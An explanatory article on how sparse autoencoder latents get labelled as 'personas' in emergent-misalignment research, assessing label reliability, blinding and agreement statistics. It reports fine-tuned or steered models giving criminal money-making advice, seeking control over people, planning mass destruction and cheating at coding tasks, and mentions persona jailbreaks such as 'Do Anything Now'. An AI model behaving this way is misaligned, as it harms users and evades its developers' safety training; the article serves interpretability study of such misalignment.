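# Reliability of the labels given to sparse autoencoder latents identified as personas

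## Sparse autoencoder latents and how they get labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a few units in a large dictionary. Each unit is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. Training gives each latent a number but no label. People or other language models add the label afterwards, usually by reading passages of text on which the latent is strongly active. Most labels describe something mundane, such as a topic, a common misspelling or a turn of phrase. A few describe a kind of character, such as a villain or a sarcastic adviser, and a latent with such a label is a persona latent. Since 2025, researchers have used persona latents to explain why training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in general. How far these labels can be trusted depends on what an SAE computes and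 how the labels are assigned.

### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, the activation vector. Single entries in that list rarely correspond to anything a person could name. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give the usual reason, superposition: the model encodes more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap. An SAE is an attempt to pull them apart. The baseline version in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, takes two lines:

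$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E\,(x - c) + b\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = D\,z + c$$

Here x is the activation vector for one token. The encoder, in the first line, subtracts a constant vector c from x, compares the result with each of n learned patterns (the rows of the matrix E), and adds an offset from b to each comparison. The ReLU function then sets negative values to zero, giving z, a list of n activations, one per latent, where n is much larger than the length of x. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each latent's activation by its decoder direction (the latent's column of the matrix D), sums the results, and adds c back to give x̂, the rebuilt vector.

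Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activation, which pushes most latents to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token. The best-known persona latents come from a TopK SAE that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained it on the base model of GPT-4o, with 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active per token.

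For example, suppose activation vectors have only two entries, c is zero, and one latent has an offset of −1 and (0.6, 0.8) as both its encoder row and its decoder direction. The model's input is "The villain laughed".

| Token | Activation vector x | Before ReLU | Latent's activation | Contribution to x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0.5, 0.2) | −0.54 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| villain | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
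| laughed | (3, 2) | 2.4 | 2.4 | (1.44, 1.92) |

At "laughed", this latent supplies (1.44, 1.92) of the vector (3, 2). Other latents have to supply the remaining (1.56, 0.08), and any part they don't supply is reconstruction error. The labels "villain" and "verbs in the past tense" fit these numbers about equally well, and the training loss can't determine which is correct because it contains no term for meaning.

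### Emergent misalignment and model diffing

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code and found that it then gave malicious replies to prompts unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data is called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language account of that work, includes an example in which the models are asked for ten quick ways to make money. The ordinary GPT-4o lists freelance work first, while the version fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice starts with robbing a bank, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

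Model diffing looks for the cause inside the model, by comparing internal activity before and after fine-tuning or between two fine-tuned versions. One runs both models on the same prompts (44 of them, in this line of work), passes the activations through one SAE, and averages each latent's activation over all tokens and prompts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, write the activation shift of latent i as

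$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}}$$

where each Z is such an average. Their reference model is one that they fine-tuned on good answers in the same domain, so a latent that rises merely because the data is medical should cancel out. Wang and colleagues subtracted the original model instead. They ranked all 2.1 million latents by the increase, kept the top 1,000, tested each by pushing the model along its decoder direction, and ended with ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment. Only then did they interpret them. The bottom of the ranking matters too. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers report latents whose activation falls after fine-tuning and which can re-align a misaligned model when someone turns them back up, so a rise in persona latents is not the whole of the change.

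The name "persona" comes from explanations of the shift. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, the first and largest phase of training on general text. They propose that fine-tuning on wrong answers amplifies a bad character, because such a character makes those answers more probable, and that the character's other habits become stronger too. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, generalises this by treating each training example as evidence about the assistant's character, so insecure code is evidence that the assistant is malicious, subversive or generally sarcastic.

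The claim that a latent represents a character depends on its label, but the measurements of its effects do not. Whatever the latent is called, it becomes more active after fine-tuning, adding its direction to GPT-4o produces misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppresses them. If the latent that Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona" should instead be labeled "offensive language", the same measurements would be evidence that fine-tuning amplifies a style, and a separate argument would be needed to show that it amplifies a villainous character. Labels can also affect which latents are tested. Vetter and colleagues used the labels of the most-shifted latents to pick around 30 per model for causal testing, so a bad label there could exclude a relevant latent from the experiment.

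### The labelling pipeline

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied this method to neurons, the language model's own units, before it was used on SAEs. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they gave GPT-4 text excerpts together with a neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation, which was scored by how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI reported in an announcement with the same title that the vast majority of explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, and that a little over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

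Later work keeps the three steps and changes the parts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical version for SAEs:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large body of text (10 million tokens of web data, in their case) and record where each latent is active.
2. Choose passages for each latent and show them to a labeler, the person or model that writes the label. Theirs was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which saw 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed.
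3. Give the label and other passages to a scorer, the person or model that has to work out from the label alone where the latent is active.

At that setting, they estimate the cost at about $200 per million latents. One latent in their paper is active on phrases like "will return", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the labeler described it as responding to words for directional movement or change, often a reversal.

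The label depends on which passages are chosen in step 2. Top-activating examples, the passages on which a latent is most active, tend to yield a concise, specific label that misses much of what else activates the latent. Sampling evenly from weak to strong activations can instead produce a label too broad to be informative. Passage length also matters, probably more for personas than for most latents. Paulo and colleagues expect 32-token passages to work poorly for latents that reflect something over a longer stretch of text. Many of the latents that Wang and colleagues found reflect properties of long chunks of a document, and the particular tokens on which they are active have no obvious relation to the label.

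Three scores recur in the literature.

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts the latent's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual values, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.
- **Detection.** The scorer sees whole passages, some that activate the latent and some that do not, and sorts them by the label.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fall where the latent is active.

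Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) report the area under the ROC curve for detection and fuzzing in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. This is the chance that the scorer ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A label that identifies the right tokens but the wrong contexts may do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

The toy latent, whose true activations were 0, 1.0 and 2.4, can illustrate simulation. A scorer with the label "villains and what they do" might predict 0, 5 and 5, which correlates with the truth at about 0.81. With "verbs in the past tense" it might predict 0, 0 and 5, for a correlation of about 0.91. Three tokens prove nothing about real latents, but incompatible labels can both score well when the test passages do not separate them. Gao and colleagues describe a real case from the 2023 work, a unit that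 is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored highly, because the score depended much more on catching true cases than on avoiding false alarms. Persona labels seem exposed to the same failure. If all the toxic text in the test comes from a character, a persona label could score well even for a latent that responds to any toxic text.

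By 2026, researchers had several alternatives to generating a label from passages in a single pass. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent, a language model that runs its own tests. The agent proposes a label, writes prompts that should activate the latent and near misses that should not, and revises the label for up to ten rounds. The near misses directly address the "stop" problem. Meng and colleagues fine-tune a language model to write a label when they inject a decoder direction into its activations, so it needs no passages at labelling time. However, both its training labels and the labels they grade it against come from top-activating examples. Agreement ranged from about 4% for a late layer of their smallest model to 80.5% for their largest model on one test set, and they note that agreement does not establish that a label is correct. Simulation, an older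 method, is still among the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues examine.

### Labels from steering and from the logit lens

Everything in the basic pipeline starts from text that activates a latent, and produces an input-side label. An output-side label describes what the latent does to the text that the model writes. Steering is the most direct way to get one. The researcher adds a multiple of the decoder direction d to the model's activations h at a chosen layer,

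$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

and reads what comes out. In the toy case α = 5 would add (3, 4) to the vector of every token, including "The", on which the latent had been silent. So steering puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce, and a large enough α wrecks the output. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength for each latent to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

The logit lens lists the tokens whose output vectors align best with a latent's decoder direction. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, which the model uses to compute the probability that the token comes next. For a latent that Wang and colleagues labelled "scathing review", the list includes "miserable", "pathetic", "dreadful" and "lousy", which fits the label. The technique needs no generated text and takes little compute, but it returns isolated words, which make it hard to recognise a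 character.

Input-side and output-side labels often differ. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, though no simple description covers the text that activates it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on words for cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Among latents for which they had reliable input and output labels, the two labels were not equivalent in 70.7% of cases. For a persona latent, "active on quotations from villains" and "makes the model talk like a villain" are separate findings, but a single short name can refer to either, so readers can't tell from the name which one the evidence supports.

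### Three questions about a label

A label is reliable if another labeler, or the same one on another day with other passages, would write the same thing. Experimenters can measure this without knowing the right answer, by repeating the work and computing agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues study only the reliability of scores and treat it as a precondition for any claim that the scores capture interpretability. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that SAE latents come with no ground-truth explanation, so they use consensus among independent labelers as a stand-in. They acknowledge that labelers that share a bias will agree with each other even when they are wrong.

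A label is valid if it is true, which depends on what the label is taken to claim. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two readings. On the observational reading, the unit is active on all text that refers to the concept and no other text. On the interventional reading, the unit is a causal mediator of the concept, so changing the unit changes how the model handles the concept. A simulation score provides evidence about the observational reading, and only for the passages tested, while steering provides evidence about the interventional reading.

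A label can be reliable and true and still add nothing to the activation data. "Active on quotations from morally questionable characters" may accurately summarize the passages behind it, but anyone who has those passages already knows that. A label has predictive content if it lets someone expect something the activation data does not already contain. From the label "persona", someone might expect the latent to stay active while a villain is being polite, or steering to bring out habits that fit the character but appear nowhere in the top-activating examples. OpenAI reasons this way when it suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave in other situations. The second question has no obvious answer if the label is "offensive language".

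## How published persona latents were named

Two studies from 2025 give enough detail to reconstruct how a latent got "persona" in its name. Wang and colleagues tested what their latents do, then labelled the ones they kept. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, already had labels when they chose which latents to present. These two orders allow different mistakes. Labels written before selection can determine which latents are published, while later labels can be influenced by what the labeler has learned about the latents' effects.

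### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues began with nine misaligned versions of GPT-4o, eight fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They averaged each latent's activation shift over all nine and numbered the latents by rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest average rise.

They then steered ordinary GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents at a single strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation vector at that layer. They retested the 40 latents that produced the most misaligned answers at fifteen strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. Each latent's final score came from the highest strength that stayed within the limit on incoherent answers, and the paper focuses on the ten highest-scoring latents. Latents #1 to #9 are not among them, although their activation rose more than that of #10, and the paper does not label them.

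The main strength of this design is that a bad label can't have influenced which ten latents were kept, because a GPT-4o grader scored the answers before any latent had a label.

The selection is also fairly robust to a change of prompts, at least for the latents that matter most to the persona explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with examples from the fine-tuning datasets instead of the evaluation prompts. "Toxic persona" and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, so all four would still have reached the steering test. "Conflict in fiction" and "first person narrative" fell out of the top 1,000.

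### The ten labels

Wang and colleagues labelled the latents using two public text collections, WebText (web pages) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million real conversations with chatbots). They read the passages on which each latent was most active, and had OpenAI's o3 model write explanations using the method Bills and colleagues had developed for neurons. They also listed each latent's logit-lens tokens. Each latent received a short name and a longer description.

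| Latent | Short name | Logit-lens tokens | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | toxic persona | /car, allot, killing, attackers, executions, assault, freeing | toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | sarcastic advice | align, Spe, preferably, mission, compose, missions, util, cycles | bad-advice satire encouraging unethical or reckless schemes |
| #31 | sarcasm/satire | fake, Pam, fake, pretend, Pret, Fake, Galileo, ang | sarcasm and satire tone in reported speech |
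| #55 | sarcasm in fiction | magically, Idi, idiot, rob, sharing, hollywood, scheme, /dev | sarcastic fan-fiction action and comedic Q&A banter |
| #340 | "what not to do" | polar, misuse, prematurely, dishonest, underestimate, quickest | sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| #274 | conflict in fiction | punish, creepy, carn, sinister, dear, twisting, Cree, creatures | fan-fiction snippets of diverse pop-culture franchises |
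| #401 | misc. fiction/narration | liberated, rehabil, rehabilitation, otherwise, unlike, rescued | mixed-genre textual corpus |
| #249 | understatement | casually, harmless, Accident, -simple, ordinary, accident, /simple | downplayed significance in fictional narratives |
| #269 | scathing review | miserable, pathetic, utterly, dreadful, lousy, terrible, crappy | snarky negative entertainment and experience reviews |
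| #573 | first person narrative | relish, joy, joy, pervers, /br, paradox, embrace, invites | English first-person reflective prose and dialogue |

Only one of the ten latents has "persona" in its short name, and its description mentions a kind of speech and a kind of relationship but no character. Wang and colleagues don't state which half of each entry came from o3 and which from a person. If the descriptions are mostly o3's, a person added "persona". Similarly, "conflict" appears in the short name of #274 but not in its description, which mentions fan fiction. The word may have come from tokens such as "punish" and "sinister".

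The tokens are much more helpful for some labels than for others. A reader who hadn't seen the label "understatement" could guess it from its tokens, but the tokens for "sarcastic advice" ("align", "mission", "util") suggest corporate planning, if they suggest anything.

The labels for #401 and #573 are vague enough to suggest that labeling largely failed. "Mixed-genre textual corpus" would fit a large part of the internet. Yet both latents are among the ten that most strongly push GPT-4o toward misaligned answers, so a latent can have a large effect on misalignment without anyone finding a persona in it. The vagueness also counts in the labelers' favour, because they labeled #401 as miscellaneous fiction when someone determined to find villains could probably have read one into "rescued", "liberated" and "rehabilitation".

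### The case for "toxic persona"

An appendix gives five kinds of evidence for naming latent #10 "toxic persona". "Toxic" and "persona" are separate claims, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

1. **Web passages.** On ordinary web text, Wang and colleagues report, the latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The three passages they print in the appendix are more mixed: a transcript of captured German airmen laughing about their attacks, a mock-patriotic essay about Texas, and a news story about an award for sexist remarks. OpenAI's plain-language account prints the airmen again and adds two pieces of fiction in which a character schemes or boasts. Three of these five passages quote an identifiable speaker. All five would also fit a label like "callous or offensive talk", so they support "toxic" well and "persona" only in part.

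2. **Chat passages.** In the chat version of GPT-4o the latent is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a chatbot past its safety training), on replies to them, and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. One of the three printed examples has the assistant play a career counsellor with no ethics. In the other two the user asks for a toxic reply or for more offensive examples, and the printed text contains no character for the assistant to play. Again the evidence is better for "toxic".

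3. **Persona jailbreaks.** Among jailbreak prompts, the latent is more active on those that give the assistant a new character than on those that use some other trick, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. This is the best evidence for "persona", because both groups try to get harmful output and only one relies on a character. It isn't a clean separation, though. The question used to sort the prompts asked for a persona that was "transgressive", so the persona prompts may also be nastier in tone, and there was no comparison with harmless characters.

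4. **Steered answers.** GPT-4o steered with the latent answers in the style of a comically evil character. Offered a wish, it wants unlimited control over people's lives, and its design for a religion relies on fear and obedience. The same attitude across unrelated questions is some support for "persona". But a chatbot answers in the first person, and these prompts ask it for wishes and plans. A direction that only added violent or domineering content would probably come out sounding like a villain too.

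5. **Logit lens.** The decoder direction aligns best with tokens about killing, attacks and executions. That supports violence as a subject, and it has no bearing on "persona".

Wang and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the latent corresponds to toxic or intentionally harmful expression. Because it repeatedly appears where a distinct character is involved, they also interpret it as a simulated character with consistent traits rather than as a trait. Only the jailbreak comparison directly tests whether it represents a character or a trait. None of the five tests includes a courteous villain, or toxic writing matched for severity with and without a speaker, which are the cases that would help distinguish the two interpretations.

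The same team wasn't entirely consistent about the name. In June 2025 OpenAI's account called what appears to be this latent (the airmen are its first example too) the "misaligned persona" latent. "Toxic" describes the text that activates the latent, while "misaligned" describes its effect on GPT-4o. The account also puts a heading above each passage, "Nazi war criminal", "Fiction villain" and "Misogynist", so readers see a type of person before they read the text. The paper uses "misaligned persona" for the whole group of latents, as does the abstract that Wang and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, which calls the single latent "toxic persona".

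There also seems to be no fixed rule for when a latent is called a persona. In a side experiment on models trained to cheat at coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found a latent that is highly active on conversations in which one character lies to another, and named it "deception". They could have called it "deceptive persona", following their reasoning for #10, or called #10 "toxicity", following their reasoning here. Similarly, in the follow-up on helpful-assistant features, OpenAI lists one latent as "explanatory content" and then discusses it as an "assistant persona".

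### How sarcasm became a persona

Wang and colleagues link six of the other nine latents to sarcasm. They treat #340, #249 and #269 as loosely related, and they group #89, #31 and #55 under the name "sarcastic persona" for two reasons. On web text, the latents in this group are active on sarcastic advice, reports of someone's sarcasm, and sarcastic remarks by fictional characters, all of which might involve playing a sarcastic character. On chat data, all three are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant.

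The appendix prints passages for each latent, and they make a weaker case than the summary does.

The printed examples for latent #31 are three web passages and three chat passages, and all six contain the word "sarcastic" or "sarcasm". One describes a politician "adopting a sarcastic tone", and another describes an assistant football coach whose answers were laced with sarcasm. The chat users ask for articles in a sarcastic style, but none asks the assistant to be a sarcastic person. A label such as "text in which someone mentions sarcasm" fits all six. Sarcastic passages that never use the word would distinguish this label from the published persona label, but the printed set includes none.

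The web passages for #89 fit its name well. One is a spoof yoga class with instructions to crash onto the mat, and another is a guide to creating a hostile workplace. The chat passages fit less well. Two of the three come from exchanges in which the assistant gives the opposite of its normal answer, and the one about choosing a bad password isn't noticeably sarcastic. "Opposite of good advice" would describe the chat passages at least as well.

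None of the three web passages for latent #55, "sarcasm in fiction", is plainly fiction. They are an anecdote about an awkward question on disability, a first-person account of a political conversation over vodka, and an email exchange about unpaid design work. The chat passages do include a clear character, a biology teacher who gives a student mocking replies.

A reader who had only the passages Wang and colleagues picked as illustrations would have trouble choosing "sarcastic persona" over several plainer names. This doesn't refute the label, because three or six passages are too few to do so, and Wang and colleagues presumably read more than they printed, though they don't give the number.

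The paper uses "persona" in two senses, which is part of the difficulty. In the appendix on latent #10, it means a simulated character, in contrast to a trait. In the discussion of earlier work, it means any consistent behavioural, epistemic or stylistic quality in a model's responses. A habit of sarcasm is almost by definition a persona in the broad sense, but calling it one in the narrow sense requires evidence that the model represents a sarcastic character, which most of the printed passages don't provide.

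Wang and colleagues group the toxic and sarcastic latents under a broader name, "misaligned persona" latents, and use them to explain how the effects of narrow training spread. A reader who saw only that name would not guess that one of the latents is described as "sarcasm and satire tone in reported speech". Wang and colleagues also checked whether the latents might all be the same, and found that their decoder directions are more alike than those of random latents but not equivalent. This is a reason to keep separate labels, but it doesn't help to decide whether any of the latents is a character.

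### Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen did this work in May 2025 in the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentored by Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey. They dropped the project when they learned of OpenAI's, and published what they had as a partial replication. They used two small chat models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Their SAEs had 131,072 latents, about a sixteenth as many as OpenAI's, and were trained partly on chat data, including a small amount of misaligned text.

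They also ranked latents differently. They took each model's average activation vector at the last token before the answer, subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and compared the difference with every decoder direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They kept the 200 closest latents at each layer and steered with each one while the model answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet. A latent's "steering effect" was how far steering with it could move the probability of the bad option. They concentrated on layer 11 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen, within the range of layers where the effects were largest. They acknowledge that a latent would score well if it merely made the letter A more likely.

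Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the latents. For each one, it received 16 top-activating examples, eight from chats and eight from general text, then wrote a one-sentence description and rated the latent's relevance to misalignment from 0 to 10. Arditi and Chen then reviewed the top 200 by hand, "heavily aided" by Claude's descriptions, Claude's ratings and the steering effects, and picked ten latents per model that they found particularly interesting. They give no cutoff for any of the three, and call the process "quite manual".

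The labels therefore influenced which latents were selected. A latent with a large effect but a dull description, like OpenAI's #401, would have been unlikely to make the list. The twenty published latents are evidence that Llama and Qwen contain latents with alarming descriptions that also affect behaviour, but not that such latents make up most of what fine-tuning changed, because an alarming description helped each one get selected.

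Most of the twenty descriptions are not about personas. Only two, both from Qwen, are mainly about characters. One covers fictional villains, and the other covers mischievous or troublesome people in stories. Several describe topics, including scams, climate change denial, hopelessness, and code for attacking websites. Arditi and Chen gave eight of the twenty their own short names, which can be compared with Claude's versions.

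| Latent | Claude's description, shortened | Name given by Arditi and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 87027 | jailbreak attempts, and instructions to ignore safety rules or act unethically | evil persona |
| Llama 16205 | abusive relationships and manipulation, including educational discussion | psychological manipulation |
| Llama 33274 | "opposite" or "anti" framing, especially jailbreaks with characters such as "AntiGPT" | opposite |
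| Llama 127533 | offensive speech, especially prompts for role-play as a demographic group | about to output discriminatory content |
| Llama 110281 | deliberately absurd or made-up content | nonsense / absurdity |
| Qwen 129593 | graphic violence, torture and sexual assault | cruelty / sadism |
| Qwen 89766 | fictional villains with malevolent aims | fictional villain |
| Qwen 94077 | sarcastic phrases, such as mock agreement | sarcasm |

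In two rows, the human name is based partly on steering. Claude described Qwen 129593 by its subject matter, while Arditi and Chen called it sadism because the steered model talked about enjoying other people's pain. They named Llama 87027 an "evil persona" after seeing that its top examples included versions of "Do Anything Now" that ask for an evil character. "Do Anything Now" is a well-known jailbreak that has the chatbot play a character without restrictions. The steered model also produced eager plans for mass destruction. Both names sensibly summarize the top examples and the steered output together.

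Claude's description of Llama latent 33274 mentions personas, but Arditi and Chen left them out of their label because they found the latent active on opposites and antonyms in general. A persona label needs this kind of check, and their post has no comparable one for latent 87027.

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs and gives each latent its own page, lists two other labels for 87027. One, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, is the single word "don". The other, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at Arditi's request, is about words and phrases for violent, destructive or unethical actions and intentions. The logit-lens tokens on the page, such as "_updates", "uint" and "Libraries", don't clarify what the latent represents. The latent therefore has four labels, and only the people who had seen the steered answers used the word "persona". But the Neuronpedia labelers may never have seen the "Do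 Anything Now" prompts, because the site's pages display examples from general text only. The disagreement could come from the choice of passages as much as from what each labeler knew.

After a reader asked under the post whether a second fine-tuning run would turn up the same latents, Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model three times with different random seeds. For Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents appeared in all three runs, including all ten on the published list. For Qwen, 158 of the top 200 appeared in all three runs, including five of the ten published latents, and nine of the ten appeared in at least two. The ranking is therefore fairly repeatable, but Arditi and Chen do not report repeating the labelling.

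Arditi and Chen also compared their chosen latents with 100 random ones, and measured the chosen latents in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. The chosen Llama latents' activations rose more with bad advice, but they also rose with good advice, by an amount that Arditi and Chen found surprising. They guess, with extremely low confidence, that the original chat model heavily suppresses these latents and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression. The rise with good advice doesn't fit very well with a name like "evil persona", which suggests something that only bad training would bring out. Both comparisons are controls for the activation change but not for the labels, since the post gives no labels for the 100 random latents.

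### Labelling without blinding

The human labeling in both studies was not blind, because the labelers knew, or could easily have known, which latents mattered and why. At OpenAI, the steering came before the interpretation, and one small group was responsible for both, according to the paper's list of contributions. Tom Dupré la Tour designed the model diffing and identified the toxic persona latent, Alex Makelov collected the steered answers, and Dan Mossing led the analysis of top-activating examples. Arditi and Chen could see the steering effects when they chose their labels.

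It is less certain whether the language models were blind to what the researchers were looking for. o3 may have been effectively blind if its prompt contained only passages, but Wang and colleagues print neither the prompt nor o3's explanations, so readers can't compare those explanations with the team's decisions. Claude was asked both to describe each latent and to rate its relevance to misalignment. Arditi and Chen don't specify whether both requests were in one prompt. If they were, the prompt revealed what the researchers were looking for before Claude wrote its descriptions.

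Both texts lack several ordinary safeguards. Neither team reports using a second labeler who did not know the steering results, and neither lists the labels it rejected. Neither gives a simulation, detection or fuzzing score for any persona label, even though both cite Bills and colleagues, whose method includes a scoring step. Neither publishes labels for a comparison group. For OpenAI, the obvious group would be the 30 latents that reached the last round of steering but did not make the final ten. If half of those were also about sarcasm or nasty characters, the labels of the ten would explain much less than they seem to.

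It is hard to say how much the researchers' knowledge of the results distorted the labels. That knowledge would tend to bias labels toward malice and toward characters, because the researchers were trying to explain why a model had started to behave like a bad person. The label "toxic persona" seems to show this bias, because it differs from its own description. So does "evil persona", where the three automated labels mention no persona. But "misc. fiction/narration", "first person narrative" and "opposite" are very unlikely to have been chosen to fit a theory about villains.

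Wang and colleagues don't discuss blinding. They defend the name of #10 by arguing that several kinds of evidence support it, which partly answers the worry about bias. A reader's expectations can influence how they interpret web passages, but not which tokens align with a decoder direction. Those expectations also couldn't have affected how o3-mini classified the jailbreak prompts, because it was asked about each prompt's text and not about the latent. When these results agree with what people saw in the passages, bias becomes a less likely explanation. Arditi and Chen provide some further support, because they also found latents that are active on persona jailbreaks, and latents for undesirable traits such as sarcasm and manipulation, using different models and SAEs and a different ranking.

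The evidence for "toxic" is convincing because the tokens, the passages and the steered answers all agree, and the tokens didn't depend on a reader's interpretation. The evidence for "persona" is weaker. The tokens don't support it, and the passages and steered answers rely on interpretation by people who knew the results. The only other evidence is the jailbreak comparison, which the team designed after noticing jailbreaks among the latent's top examples. The second study isn't fully independent either, because Arditi and Chen wrote it up after reading the first, adopted its vocabulary, and chose latents partly by their descriptions. A blind check of the ten latents would have taken little work. A few outsiders could have written labels for their top passages, mixed with those of the 30 latents that failed the steering test, with the latent numbers removed.

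## Experiments that repeat the labelling and scoring

Neither of the 2025 persona studies reports repeating its labelling. The closest evidence comes from experiments on ordinary latents, in which researchers varied one part of the pipeline, such as the passages or the labeler, and measured how much the result changed. They mostly used the intraclass correlation for scores and Cohen's kappa for categories.

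### Measuring agreement

The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies to numbers. When an experimenter scores the same latents several times, some of the variation comes from stable differences between latents and the rest comes from the repetition. The ICC is the first part as a share of the total:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

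Suppose someone scores three latents twice.

| Latent | First run | Second run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Each latent's two scores differ by 0.10, so the variance within latents is 0.005. The three latents' means have a variance of 0.0175. Noise alone would produce a variance of 0.0025 (half of 0.005, because each mean averages two scores), so real differences between latents account for the remaining 0.015. The ICC is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.005) = 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues follow a common convention in which an ICC of 0.75 or more is good, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything lower is poor.

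The ICC can be low even when the scoring is good, if the latents are too similar for the scoring to distinguish. If the three means were 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, with the same gap of 0.10 between runs, their variance would be 0.0025. Noise alone would produce that much variance, so the ICC would be zero, although the scoring is as precise as before. If the means varied even less, the estimate would be negative.

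Cohen's kappa applies to categories. It compares the observed agreement between two raters, p_o, with the agreement p_e that they would reach by chance if each kept using the categories as often as they do:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two labelers sort 100 latents into "persona" and "not persona". Both choose "persona" for 5 latents, each chooses it alone for another 5, and both reject it for the remaining 85. They agree on 90% of the latents. But each uses "persona" 10% of the time, so they would agree on about 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Persona latents are probably rare in most SAEs, so raw percentage agreement would make the labels look more reliable than they are.

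### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues tested two language models, the very small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual Apertus-8B. Their main SAEs had 16,384 latents for Pythia and 65,536 for Apertus. In each experiment they picked latents at random and aimed for about 250 that were active on their text, though the experiment on random draws kept only 159 for Apertus. Google's Gemini Flash wrote each label from ten 32-token passages and did all the scoring.

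The experiments used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score called purity. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the label. The score is high when the passages that express the label most clearly are also the ones on which the latent is most active.

They then varied four things separately:

- **Corpus.** They labelled and scored the same latents on the Pile (a mixed collection on which both SAEs were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub.
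- **Draw.** They took ten passages at random from each latent's 100 strongest, and did this five times.
- **Labeler.** GPT-4o-mini wrote a second label from the same ten passages that Gemini Flash had read.
- **Wording.** Gemini Flash rewrote each label three times, with instructions to keep the meaning.

The resulting ICCs are below, with Pythia first and Apertus second in each cell.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
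|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Labeler | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

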